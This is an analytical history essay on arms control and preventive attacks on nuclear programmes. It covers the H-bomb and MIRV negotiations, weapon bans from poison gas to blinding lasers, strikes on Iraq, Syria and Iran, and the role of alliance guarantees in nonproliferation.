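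Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1950 and wrote roughly thirty years later, so he had no direct knowledge of what Stalin thought. His judgement is still some evidence, because he became a famous advocate of arms control and had no reason to excuse the American decision.

The dates in the Soviet records mostly support him. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Soviet intelligence was collecting reports on an American superbomb by 1945. That November a Soviet physicist asked Niels Bohr about such a weapon, and Bohr said he didn't believe in it. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed account of American ideas. In June the Soviet government ordered its designers to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and Sakharov joined the work that month. By autumn he had proposed surrounding an atomic bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel,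 the design the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

The Soviet project was therefore about a year and a half old when Truman made his decision, and American restraint in 1950 could not have kept it from starting. But it began only as a study, in response to news of American research. A conference in June 1949 recommended how to organise the next stage, yet Beria took no new administrative decision until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that Soviet leaders were watching the Americans, though it doesn't prove that they would have held back if the Americans had.

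An offer would at least have tested Soviet intentions easily, since it would have required no inspectors on Soviet soil. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted, and the evidence gives little reason to think so. But the evidence that he would have refused is weaker than it is for the atomic bomb, where Stalin had ordered a crash programme before anyone made him a proposal.

Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test, and his successors showed more alarm about the new weapons. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, quotes the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, saying in March 1954 that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Eisenhower and Churchill were just as shaken by reports of the American test. Holloway's account suggests that any early ban would have been difficult because leaders came to fear the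 hydrogen bomb largely as a result of the explosions. Before the American test in November 1952, they would have had to give up the bomb on the basis of calculations alone.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and they checked compliance from a distance, much as Fermi and Rabi had expected. By then all three had the hydrogen bomb. France and China refused to join and tested their own hydrogen bombs within five years.

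### MIRVs and the talks of 1970

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and sends each to its own target. After the rocket burns out, a small manoeuvring stage called the bus changes course slightly before releasing each warhead. The American military wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, since each missile would give the defenders several objects to shoot down. MIRVs were also a cheap way to hit more targets without building more missiles.

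The United States flew its first two MIRV missiles on the same day, 16 August 1968. Minuteman III would sit in underground silos and carry three warheads, and Poseidon would go on submarines and carry about ten. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that dropped three warheads in a pattern, but it had no missile that could aim each warhead separately.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, when the American tests had been under way for more than a year. Critics in Congress wanted a halt before it was too late, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both governments to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons.

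That same month the negotiators met in Vienna, and each government offered a ban that suited its own position.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors at missile sites | Required | Refused |

The American offer would have stopped Soviet engineers from testing a MIRV when American engineers had already learned most of what they needed. The United States could also have kept making and storing the parts. Under the Soviet offer, Soviet engineers could have caught up through testing, and the Americans could not have checked whether Soviet factories were producing the weapon. The American demand for inspectors made a Soviet refusal almost certain, and officials in Washington knew it. Neither government improved its offer much.

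The US Air Force began installing Minuteman III that June, and Poseidon went to sea in 1971. The SALT agreements of 1972 limited missile defences, which removed one of the original reasons for MIRVs, but did not limit MIRVs themselves. The Soviet Union flew its first MIRV missiles in 1973 and began deploying them within about two years. Its missiles were larger than the American ones, so they could carry more or heavier warheads. By the late 1970s American planners feared that part of the Soviet force could destroy most of the Minuteman silos in a surprise attack.

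Henry Kissinger, who had run the American side of the negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." In his memoirs, however, he defended the decision to go ahead with MIRVs.

His regret is evidence that MIRVs turned out badly for the United States, but it doesn't show that a ban was achievable. The most plausible missed chance is a ban on flight tests alone, without inspectors. One side would have had to propose it in 1968 or very early in 1969, when the Americans had made only a few flights and a ban would have preserved a smaller American lead. Talks might have started in the autumn of 1968, but President Johnson called them off because the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia that August, four days after the first American MIRV flights.

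### Why a completed test series closes the chance

Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The United States eventually put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and around ten on each of 496 submarine missiles without adding any launchers, so a launcher count from satellite images would have shown almost no change.

Flight tests are much harder to hide. Long-range missiles fly thousands of kilometres, ships and radars near the landing area can track each warhead separately, and receivers can pick up the radio signals the missile sends back to its engineers. No military would rely on a complicated bus that had never flown, so a country that saw no MIRV tests could be fairly sure that its rival had no usable MIRVs.

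Once the tests are finished, the owner can install the weapon without flying it again, so a rival can no longer infer from a lack of tests that the silos don't contain it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 dealt with this problem by counting every missile of a type that had ever flown with MIRVs as if it carried them. This rule let the negotiators set a ceiling on missiles with MIRVs, but they could no longer check a ban from a distance.

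Bargaining also becomes harder once testing begins. Before either country has tested, a test ban leaves both equally ignorant. If only one has finished testing, a ban makes its advantage permanent, so the other will want to run its own tests before it signs. Once both have finished, a ban on further tests lets both keep their weapons, and getting rid of them would require each country to give up something it already has. The same reasoning applies to the hydrogen bomb between 1952 and 1955.

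A missed chance to ban a weapon can return if governments later accept inspectors. Under the START treaty of 1991, American and Soviet inspectors could look at the front of a selected missile and count its warheads, an intrusion that Moscow had refused in 1970. A ban that comes after a weapon has been tested can also still prevent the next version, if the new design would need its own tests.

### Gas, battleships, germs and lasers

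The ban on poison gas failed despite an early start. In 1899, when hardly anyone had developed a gas shell, a peace conference at The Hague produced a declaration against projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused to sign, partly because nobody yet knew whether gas would be useful or any crueller than other weapons.

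Germany did accept the declaration. In April 1915, with the armies in France and Belgium stuck in trenches, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine near Ypres and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied lines. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain responded with its own gas attack five months later. The violation was obvious without inspectors, but detecting it did little good because Germany faced no penalty that mattered more to it than a breakthrough at the front.

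The Washington Naval Treaty came much later in its arms race. By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan had large battleship programmes. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap thirty capital ships, half of them still under construction. The treaty, signed in February 1922, fixed total battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also stopped most new battleship construction for ten years.

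The governments broadly kept to these limits until the end of 1936, when the treaty expired after Japan gave notice. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so a navy could exceed the permitted size of a ship by some thousands of tons but could hardly hide a whole ship. The governments competed instead in building cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Fourteen years was a good result for an agreement reached in the middle of an arms race. It helped that the treaty saved money, since none of the three governments could easily afford the ships it had planned.

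The United States had already developed and field-tested biological weapons when President Nixon renounced them in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer states a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections.

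The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1973 it set up an organisation called Biopreparat, which did military work behind a civilian front and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. An accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 released anthrax spores and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Such programmes are hard to detect because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and the work produces no large explosion that can be detected from far away.

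The ban on blinding lasers, agreed in October 1995, has a much better record. It forbids weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the United States was developing a similar device, which it cancelled that October. No state is known to have used a banned laser in battle since. The agreement has no inspectors either. Armies gave up very little by accepting it, because they could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy.

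### Military value, verification and timing

The table sets these cases beside the two nuclear ones.

| Weapon | Stage when governments agreed or discussed a limit | What a rival could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Barely developed | Use, but not preparation | Broken in 1915 |
| Battleships, 1922 | In service, with many more under construction | Most construction | Held until the end of 1936 |
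| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 and 1952 | Untested | Tests | Washington never made the offer |
| MIRVs, 1970 | Well into American flight tests | Flight tests, but not deployment | No agreement |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Developed and field-tested | Very little | Secret Soviet violation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes and early sales | Very little | No known use in battle |

Military value explains better than timing why some bans lasted and others failed. Timing alone explains little, since the earliest limit failed and the one that governments agreed in the middle of an arms race lasted fourteen years. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, while a German general in 1915 thought gas might break the deadlock. Military value also helps explain the case of biological weapons, which the United States gave up before it had a treaty and the Soviet Union wanted to keep.

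Inferring that a weapon had little value from the fact that states gave it up is circular. It is fairer to judge by what officials thought of the weapon when they signed the ban. Most governments in 1899 expected little from gas shells, which is one reason they were willing to ban them. The shells became more valuable later, when the First World War took a form that few of those governments had foreseen. A ban on an undeveloped weapon is easy to agree on partly because nobody knows how valuable the weapon will be, so the ban may not survive if the weapon proves valuable.

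Verification matters most for weapons that governments badly want. The naval powers cared a great deal about battleships, but each could accept a limit because it could see what the others were building. A government that cannot check on its rival may build a weapon for fear that the rival is doing so, even if it would prefer a mutual ban.

The hydrogen bomb and MIRVs needed tests that rivals could easily detect, but could then be produced in secret. A ban without inspectors therefore had to come before the tests were complete, while rivals could still verify compliance. Battleships were visible throughout their construction, which left much more time for an agreement. Biological weapons had no such visible stage, so an earlier convention without inspections would probably have been just as easy to evade.

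Six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since governments mostly negotiate over weapons they are already partly willing to limit. But the cases do suggest that a ban needs to be agreed before a weapon reaches the last stage of development that a rival can observe. Fermi and Rabi identified that stage for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, three years before the United States reached it, but an agreement would also have required a Soviet government willing to stop there.

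## Destroying a rival's programme by force

A state can attack a rival's weapons programme without the rival's agreement, whereas a ban on testing the hydrogen bomb needed Stalin's, which nobody could count on. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to forestall an imminent attack. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds that states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb more than a dozen times since 1941.

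### Why a rival's promise may not be enough

War harms both sides, so there should usually be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why governments may still fail to reach one. One of his reasons applies when a rival's power is growing. The rival may promise to demand nothing more once it has the bomb, but by then it will be able to get better terms, and nobody will be able to hold it to its promise. Its adversary can foresee this and may choose to fight while it still has the advantage.

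Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), asked how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. The rising state can make concessions now to compensate for what it will take later, but if the shift is large and fast enough, nothing it can offer will be enough. Neighbours have decades to adjust to a country's slow economic growth, but they may have less time if it builds a bomb.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out that a country has to choose to build a bomb, whereas it may grow richer without choosing to. If its enemies could see that decision and would attack in response, the country would gain nothing by starting. Debs and Monteiro therefore attribute preventive war to poor information. A government may start a programme in the hope that nobody notices, and a country may attack a rival that has no programme, as the United States did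 when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

A country that is dangerous to attack is more likely to finish its bomb. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) therefore classifies possible nuclear states by their strength relative to their enemies and the protection they had from allies, as well as by the threat they faced.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, finds war more likely when the expected change in power is large, probable and lasting. In their 2016 model, a government gets unclear signs of a rival's progress and keeps revising its estimate of how close the rival is to a bomb. Many programmes stall, so it can make sense to wait and attack only when the rival seems close. But a strike at that point may delay the programme by much less than an earlier one.

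### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A strike pays if

q × L × d > c

where q is the chance that the rival would otherwise arm, L is the loss for each year that it has the bomb, d is the number of years of delay the strike gains, and c is the cost of the strike, including any retaliation. L is set at 1 and c at 3.

| | Early strike | Late strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the rival would arm (q) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
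| Years of delay (d) | 10 | 2 |
| Expected gain (q × L × d) | 4 | 1.8 |
| Cost (c) | 3 | 3 |
| Does it pay? | Yes | No |

The late strike gains less time because by then the rival has trained staff, a stock of material and probably more than one plant. It would not be worthwhile even if the attacker were certain that the rival meant to arm, since the gain would still be only 2. If the attacker were 90 percent sure, the strike would have to delay the rival by more than three years and four months to be worthwhile.

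The early strike benefits the attacker on average, but six times in ten it would hit a country that was not going to arm. The attacker might never learn which kind of country it had hit, because a country that has no bomb ten years after a strike may have been stopped by it or may never have wanted one.

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control, and thought Moscow would probably give in. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should demand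 a Soviet withdrawal from Berlin and eastern Germany and, if Stalin refused, destroy Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb.

The United States was poorly placed to carry out such threats. David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) describes a small stockpile of bombs stored in pieces. Assembling one took 39 people more than two days, and in 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the country had owned at the end of 1948. The officers estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop its army from overrunning western Europe.

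Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that American officers and officials took preventive war more seriously than historians had recognised, although most of his evidence dates from 1949 and later. He attributes much of the American restraint to military weakness, since the war would have been long and Europe would have suffered most. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) also considers other reasons, including that officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did and that many Americans thought it was wrong to start a war. Truman said in a September 1950 broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

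It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the United States still did not attack in 1953, when it had more than a thousand bombs. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own bombs, which was a new reason for caution.

A limited raid on the Soviet programme was hardly possible during the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviets had no large plutonium reactor to bomb until mid-1948, and American intelligence knew very little about where their plants were. Stopping the programme by force would therefore have required a general war, with enormous losses.

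An ultimatum could have stopped the Soviet programme without a war, but there is little reason to think Stalin would have given in. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and he maintained the blockade for almost a year after American bombers moved to Britain. Russell did propose an ultimatum, but Truman never seriously considered it, so issuing one would have required a different president as well as a different decision.

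### China, 1963–1964

President Kennedy came closer to ordering an attack on a nuclear programme than Truman had. Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* to show that his administration did more than talk about attacking China's plants. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". William Foster, head of the American disarmament agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

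That spring the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to sign a test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, air attacks on its nuclear plants and the use of a small nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, advised that open force was unrealistic because China might sign the treaty and then break it, and an attack could lead to a wider war. He thought the prospects would be much better if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

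Kennedy therefore turned to Moscow, which had quarrelled with Beijing and stopped helping China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and told Harriman that the bomb would make the Chinese more restrained. He could also hardly have discussed attacking another communist country without damaging his own position.

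The next offer came from Taiwan in September, when Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, proposed sending commandos to the mainland in American aircraft. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far inland as Baotou, where the CIA believed China had a plutonium reactor, without being shot down. The two governments agreed to study the idea. In December the American military completed a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that the Joint Chiefs suggested looking at a nuclear attack instead.

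Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most careful analysis. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain far weaker than the United States and had been cautious about using force. In April 1964 he finished a separate study of ways to attack. He thought a team of 100 saboteurs could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would gain only "some time", perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

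Nobody doubted that China meant to arm, so in the terms of the worked example, q was close to 1. Kennedy and Johnson disagreed mainly about L, the harm that a Chinese bomb would do. Kennedy died before Johnson finished the second study and probably never saw the first.

The Americans were also mistaken about what to hit. They expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, so they concentrated on Baotou. Johnson described the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish, but the plant had made its first weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. By April China was producing nuclear components for the bomb. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the source of the uranium, and by the time Johnson completed his study, even a raid on Lanzhou might have been too late to prevent a first test.

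On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone, and the president agreed. Ten days later Bundy again sought the Soviet ambassador's cooperation, without success. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Johnson was running as the peace candidate in that November's presidential election, but Burr and Richelson think it is impossible to tell how much this influenced him.

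Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, because China did not become more aggressive once it had the bomb. This fits what Robert Johnson had predicted, so the conclusion does not rest on hindsight alone. But he had also expected an attack to remove India's most immediate reason for building its own bomb, and India carried out its first test ten years later. A fair estimate of the harm done by restraint should include some part of the Indian programme and the Pakistani one that followed.

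### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built near Baghdad. Iranian jets had attacked it the previous September but done little damage. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them against Israel.

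Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid on its Osirak reactor and started one because of it. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Her conclusion is more mixed than the common view that the raid proved an early strike works.

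Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, claimed that the programme grew from 400 people before the raid to 7,000 afterwards. Before the 2003 war, he also made claims about Iraq's weapons that turned out to be wrong, so his numbers may be unreliable, but they are broadly consistent with her account.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid gained much time, partly because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. French technicians and international inspectors would also probably have noticed an attempt to use it for a bomb. If so, Israel destroyed a plant that was unlikely to produce a weapon and gave Saddam a stronger reason to build a weapon in secret.

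The main reply is that Iraq never got the bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, credits the raids on Iraq and Syria with much longer delays than technical problems would have caused. The slower route also meant that Iraq had not finished its programme by 1991, when its invasion of Kuwait led to war with the United States and its allies.

This reply depends heavily on the invasion, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. The bombing in 1991 also failed to destroy the whole programme. Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed and that American planners did not know about some of the plants. United Nations inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme after Iraq lost the war. The raid probably delayed an Iraqi bomb if Saddam would have pursued one anyway. Otherwise, it led him to start the programme that inspectors later dismantled.

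The worked example assumed that a strike doesn't change the chance that the rival will arm. Suppose the attacker cares about the twenty years after the date when the bomb would have been ready. If the rival has a 40 percent chance of arming, the attacker should expect 0.4 × 20, or 8, years of facing a nuclear rival. An early strike that delays the bomb by ten years cuts this to 0.4 × 10, or 4. But if the strike makes the rival more determined and raises the chance to 80 percent, the expected number is 0.8 × 10, which is 8 again, so the attacker gains nothing to offset its losses from the strike.

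### Syria, 2007

The Israeli raid on Syria in September 2007 is harder to criticise. It targeted a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al Kibar, in the eastern desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the US air force could easily have done so, but that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would have caused "severe blowback".

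Israel then bombed the Syrian reactor alone. The reactor had not started up, so the bombing could not spread radioactive material from used fuel. Syria bulldozed the remains, and few governments complained. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

Syria is not known to have tried again. Its civil war began in 2011, and Islamic State later took over the region around the site, so nobody can tell how long the delay would have lasted in peacetime. American intelligence officials were confident that the raid had destroyed a reactor, but they had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for separating the plutonium. Governments that strike early often have to act despite such doubt. In Syria, waiting for a separation plant to appear would have meant waiting until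 the reactor was full of radioactive fuel.

### When states attack and how much delay they get

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) examined all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that states mostly do so when they think the other government might use the bomb or become more aggressive once it has one. Fear of retaliation or foreign criticism did not seem to deter them.

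*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) finds that a history of violent conflict between two countries is one of the strongest predictors of one attacking the other's nuclear programme. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result, which confirms the calculations but not the choice of cases.

The finding about retaliation seems inconsistent with the history. Washington held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, as Fuhrmann himself writes, and Indian officials dropped a plan to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because they feared international condemnation. This may be because the dataset combines attacks with serious plans to attack. A government could plan an attack without worrying much about retaliation, then decide against it at the last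 moment, and the dataset would still include it as a case.

The same two researchers later examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they caused delay. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because they often failed or the attacker didn't know where the important plants were. The Allied campaign against the heavy water plant in Norway is a typical wartime case. The first British commando raid, in 1942, failed, and hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set production back by only a few months.

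The attacks that gained time came long before the target was close to a bomb, which supports the worked example's comparison between early and late strikes. But an attacker can best justify a strike, legally and politically, when the danger is near, and by then the strike will probably achieve less. Sixteen attacks, several of them on the same plants, are too few to estimate reliably how many years a strike gains.

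Attacks seem to be getting more common, according to Horschig's *Replication Data for*, which covers 1942 to 2023. Some states have also targeted people. A dataset described by Georgia Tech records at least four countries capturing, threatening, injuring or killing nuclear scientists in nine national programmes. A state can kill scientists even when there is no vulnerable reactor to attack, but this is unlikely to stop a programme that has already trained thousands of others.

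States that expect an attack prepare for it. INSS warns that Israel's enemies learned from the raids on Iraq and Syria. Iraq and Syria each had one main plant above ground, whereas Iran spread its programme over several sites and put some of it inside mountains. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a programme underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security.

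### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The war lasted twelve days.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three working enrichment plants that inspectors knew of in Iran, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). Israel also hit a plant at Isfahan that converted uranium from one chemical form to another.

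Officials disagreed almost at once about how much time the strikes had gained.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | June 2025 | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Some enrichment could resume within months |
| John Ratcliffe, head of the CIA | June 2025 | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Many years |
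| US Department of Defense | July 2025 | One to two years |

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. The officials had different political interests, but they were also estimating different things. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges could well take years. Making enough material for one bomb could take much less time if Iran still had its enriched uranium and some working centrifuges.

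Most of that uranium probably survived. The IAEA estimates that when the war began Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the agency's yardstick, this would be enough for ten weapons once enriched to about 90 percent, which would not take long. Grossi said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms had been in tunnels at Isfahan, and that satellite images had shown no sign of anyone moving it. The tunnels were the only target that did not appear badly damaged. Enikos' *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek report of an interview with Grossi, describes a satellite image of a lorry entering one of the tunnels on 9 June 2025, four days before the first strikes, with 18 blue containers thought to hold highly enriched uranium.

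There may also be a fourth enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have still not seen it. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect it is inside the same tunnels, but the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

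Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites a second time. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the war continued. It also endangered reactors in other countries. On 17 May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station then needed its backup diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026).

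Iran does not seem to have rebuilt what it lost. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported that Grossi told the UN Security Council in October, sixteen months after the first strikes, that he had seen no evidence of repairs at the damaged sites. The lowest estimates of the delay therefore look too low for the plants that outsiders can see. The lack of visible repairs is weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, since Iran would have good reason to do any new work elsewhere. The second round of bombing may also have discouraged repairs that the first would not have.

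Inspectors might have settled the question, but they lost their access because of the attacks. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian sites almost every day. In 2025 they negotiated a return to some undamaged sites, but the arrangement collapsed in November after the UN brought back sanctions. By November 2026 they had no access to the main facilities except the Bushehr power station, which they visited in September. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA can't verify the highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency says it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack.

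It is also unclear whether the strikes have made Iran more or less likely to want a bomb. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, but the IAEA had found no credible sign of a coordinated one more recently. Grossi, the agency's head, said in March that the fighting might have convinced some factions in the government that they needed a nuclear weapon for protection. If he is right, Iran could follow the course Braut-Hegghammer described in Iraq, starting with far more expertise and the hardest part of enrichment already done.

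Washington wants Iran to remove or dilute its enriched uranium. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has said that not a particle of it will leave the country, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Iran also rejected a Russian proposal to take it. Two rounds of bombing have apparently left most of the uranium in place, so removing it would now require either ground troops or Iran's consent.

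## Pressure and guarantees before a state commits to the bomb

Few governments have held on to a nuclear programme as stubbornly as Iran's has. Most countries that explored a weapons programme never got a deliverable weapon, and foreign forces attacked the nuclear plants of only a few of them. The Soviet test of 1949 did not determine whether Sweden, South Korea or Brazil would build a bomb. Their governments decided later, and other countries had decades to influence each of them separately.

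In the worked example on air strikes, a strike delays the bomb by d years. Guarantees and threats can lower q, the chance that the country will arm at all. They also cost less than a war and work even if nobody knows where the plants are.

### Wanting a bomb and being able to build one

A strong country can try to keep a weaker one from building the bomb by promising to defend it, by threatening to withdraw that promise, or by cutting off aid, trade and nuclear fuel. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) offers a theory of when each of these works. In this theory, a government builds the bomb only if it is willing and able. It is willing if the security it would gain is worth more than the programme costs, and able if its enemies would lose more by attacking than by letting it finish.

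The weaker a country is militarily, the more it needs a bomb and the easier it is to attack before it has built one. An ally's protection deters an attack, which gives a weak country time to build a bomb, but a country that can rely on its ally for all its security needs has no reason to build one.

The countries that might still get the bomb are strong ones under serious threat and threatened ones whose ally is unreliable or doesn't share all their aims. Debs and Monteiro studied sixteen countries and concluded that no weak state without a protector has ever built a bomb.

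They conclude from this that a protector can stop a weak ally from building a bomb by threatening to abandon it, because the ally could not finish one alone before its enemies attacked. A strong ally could, so its protector has to offer more protection or accept the bomb.

The theory explains a good deal with few assumptions. Its weak point is measuring an ally's reliability, since a historian who knows that a country sought the bomb may be tempted to infer from this that its ally was unreliable.

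### West Germany

West Germany is a hard case for the theory. Its one serious fear was the Soviet Union. The United States shared that fear and protected West Germany with a treaty, hundreds of thousands of troops and nuclear weapons on German soil. The West German government was still interested in a bomb. In 1957 and 1958 its defence minister secretly discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and ended the talks.

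Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), studied West German policy from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that guarantees may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking the bomb. A threatened country can never be sure its protector will stay, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and a bomb. To stop it, the protector has to threaten to leave and promise to stay if the country gives up the bomb. Gerzhoy expects this to work only on countries that depend heavily on the protector's forces. West Germany did, and it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

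The political scientist Nicholas Miller finds this convincing in his review, *Article Review 50* (2016). He repeats Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which is hard to explain if guarantees remove the desire for such weapons. But he notes that Gerzhoy doesn't make clear how much reassurance is enough. In the 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. When President Johnson dropped the idea, West Germany became interested in a bomb again, although American troops were still there.

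A threat of abandonment is also useful only until the protector carries it out. Once the troops have left, the protector has nothing left to withdraw, and its former ally has a better reason to build a bomb.

### How Soviet and American interests came to coincide

In the 1950s neither superpower consistently opposed its allies having nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear weapons program until 1959. The United States placed nuclear weapons with its European allies, and in 1960 a congressional committee found that American control over some of these weapons was dangerously weak.

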